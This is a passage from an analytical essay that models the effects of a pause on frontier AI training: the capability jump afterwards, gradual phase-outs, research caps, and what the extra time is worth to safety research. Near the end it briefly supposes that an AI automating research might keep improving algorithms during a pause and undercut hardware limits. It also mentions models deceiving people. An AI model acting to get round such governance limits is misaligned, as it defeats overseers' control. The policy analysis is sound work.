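In every row of the table, AI after the jump is no more capable than it would have been without a pause. A sudden jump after two years can therefore be alarming even if no capability arrives earlier than it would have otherwise.

For a pause to bring a capability forward, the stored progress would have to exceed two normal years of progress. In the model, this happens only if

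*s* × ln *g* + ln *h* > ln *g* + ln *h*₀.

If hardware grows no faster than it would have without the pause, AI can end up ahead of the no-pause path only if the pause speeds up research (*s* > 1). If *s* is 1.2 and hardware keeps growing fourfold a year, AI is about two months ahead at the end of a two-year pause. If hardware growth slows to twofold a year, research must run 63% faster than before to match the no-pause path, or 30% faster if the normal software gain is tenfold.

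The assumption that a pause doesn't speed up research could be wrong. Companies might move staff and computing power from large training runs to experiments, or new competitors might enter while the leaders were paused. The ten-year gap in factoring records doesn't suggest that research sped up, but nobody had any special reason to work on factoring software then.

Companies could also add hardware faster than normal. Although a company can't store unused chip time, it can save the money it would have spent on training and buy a larger cluster to use when the pause ends. That would be a one-off gain, and investors might not leave so much money idle in a company that couldn't train better models.

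However, the opponents' argument does not depend on systems arriving earlier. Without a pause, effective compute in the example grows from 1 to 12 in the first year and to 144 in the second, so people have some time to study each level. If progress recovers completely after a two-year pause, effective compute jumps from 1 to 144, and people have no experience with systems in between.

### Lifting restrictions gradually

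A gradual end to the restrictions would restore some of that experience. Let *r* be the share of lost time that the field could recover. A pause of *T* years then leaves *rT* years of progress in store, and spreading it over *L* years makes progress faster than normal by a factor of

1 + *rT* / *L*.

If all the usual progress accumulated during a two-year pause, a two-year phase-out would mean progress at twice the usual speed. If half of it accumulated during a five-year pause, a five-year phase-out would mean one and a half times the usual speed. If regulators allowed only the usual speed, the field would be permanently delayed by the full length of the pause.

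Opponents of a pause have objected that even with a phase-out, the amount of hardware that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause. According to the formula, this is true whenever the phase-out lets developers recover any of the lost time. But if progress ran at twice the normal speed for two years, developers could test each new model before building the next, which they couldn't do if two years of progress came in a day.

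The steps also need to allow for scale-dependent improvements. If researchers discovered a method during the pause whose advantage grew with scale as fast as the Transformer's did, a tenfold increase in the permitted run size would raise effective compute about 24-fold. To limit each step to a tenfold increase in effective compute, regulators could raise the permitted run size only about 5.3-fold at a time. They would not know how fast the advantage grows before the first step, but they could measure it then and adjust the next one.

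A limit on measured ability, such as the perplexity limit that Pachocki suggested, would avoid this calculation. Regulators could raise the permitted ability in small steps. But the limit would work only as well as the measurement, and a model might become much better at something the test leaves out.

The model can't be used to predict whether governments would manage a careful phase-out, because that is a political question. Pressure from countries outside the agreement could force a sudden end, as the opponents expect. But governments often lift bans only in part, and OpenAI split its release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers when the US government had concerns about the model. Scher and colleagues build something similar into their treaty. Their possible conditions for ending it include a field of safety research that has solved its problems reliably for years, and a single AI project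 under global monitoring, which would not face competitors waiting to start large training runs.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research mainly because they fear that better algorithms would make a limit on training runs useless, though the restriction also reduces the software stock directly. At a threefold yearly gain, a run of 10²² operations would match the results of today's 10²⁴ run after about 4.2 years. Companies could then reach the treaty's prohibited level with runs too small to need approval, and eventually consumer computers might be enough.

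If the slower rates from small experiments apply, this would take between 10 and 18 years. But Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of progress. The experiments in the previous section suggest that the Transformer's advantage at 10²² operations is far larger, so a similar discovery could undermine a limit more quickly than that estimate implies. Their third concern is that a new approach to AI might need much less computing from the start.

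A research ban is hard to enforce because much of the research needs little equipment. The treaty would ban keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities, but about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight. Scher and colleagues would instead rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

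A pause would also hinder safety work. Opponents point out that many techniques for making models follow instructions also make them more useful, so officials would have to decide which projects count as safety research, and waiting for approval would delay all of them.

Lifland prefers to cap the computing that companies use for AI research and development. Such a cap limits how many experiments they can run, and no one has to judge their ideas to enforce it. How well this would work depends on how far researchers can replace computing with more thought. Whitfill and colleagues derive from their model that growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete must be proportional to growth in computing. If that is right, halving the growth in computing would halve the growth in task length. But they assume that software alone cannot cause a runaway acceleration, which is one of the outcomes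 a research cap is supposed to prevent.

A limit on research does little to slow hardware growth. If only a tenth of research continued for five years while the hardware available for one run kept quadrupling every year, the final jump would still be about 1,800-fold, nearly all of it from chips. If all research continued but hardware did not grow, the jump would be 243-fold. To avoid a jump, a long pause therefore needs either some control over chips as well as research, or a gradual release.

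### The value of the extra time

In the model, a pause also gives safety researchers *T* more years with the systems that existed at its start, but takes away *rT* years with the intermediate systems that the jump skips. Overall, they have (1 − *r*) × *T* more years before AI reaches any given later level.

Suppose a year with intermediate systems is worth *w* times as much to safety research as a year with older ones. A pause followed by a sudden jump then helps if *w* is less than 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of the lost time that the field recovers. If the field recovers half, the pause helps if intermediate systems are less than twice as useful to study. If it recovers everything, the pause helps only if the older systems are more useful. Phasing the pause out gradually would improve this trade-off by restoring some of the time with intermediate systems.

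Amodei's view of the 2023 letter implies that *w* was very high then. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares learning about later AI from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are highly informative and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

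As Gould and Bostock point out, his own proposal would gain much less than that, because a 60-day wait yields about four months. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short, because he doesn't expect anyone to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence in that time. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. They would plan for a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if the problem proved easier than expected.

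Amodei's delay is one example of what a company can do in a few weeks. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work was useful and did not require a stronger model. The delay is weaker evidence about the harder problem of making a model's goals reliable, where progress may depend on long experiments or new ideas.

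Waiting for more informative models before pausing also has a drawback. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model is dangerous to use, governments must control its use as well as further training. A model that could automate AI research would also keep working on algorithms during the pause, and might improve them enough to offset the limits on hardware. In the model above, a later pause would start with systems that are more useful to study, but *g* would be higher, so each year of the pause would add more software overhang.
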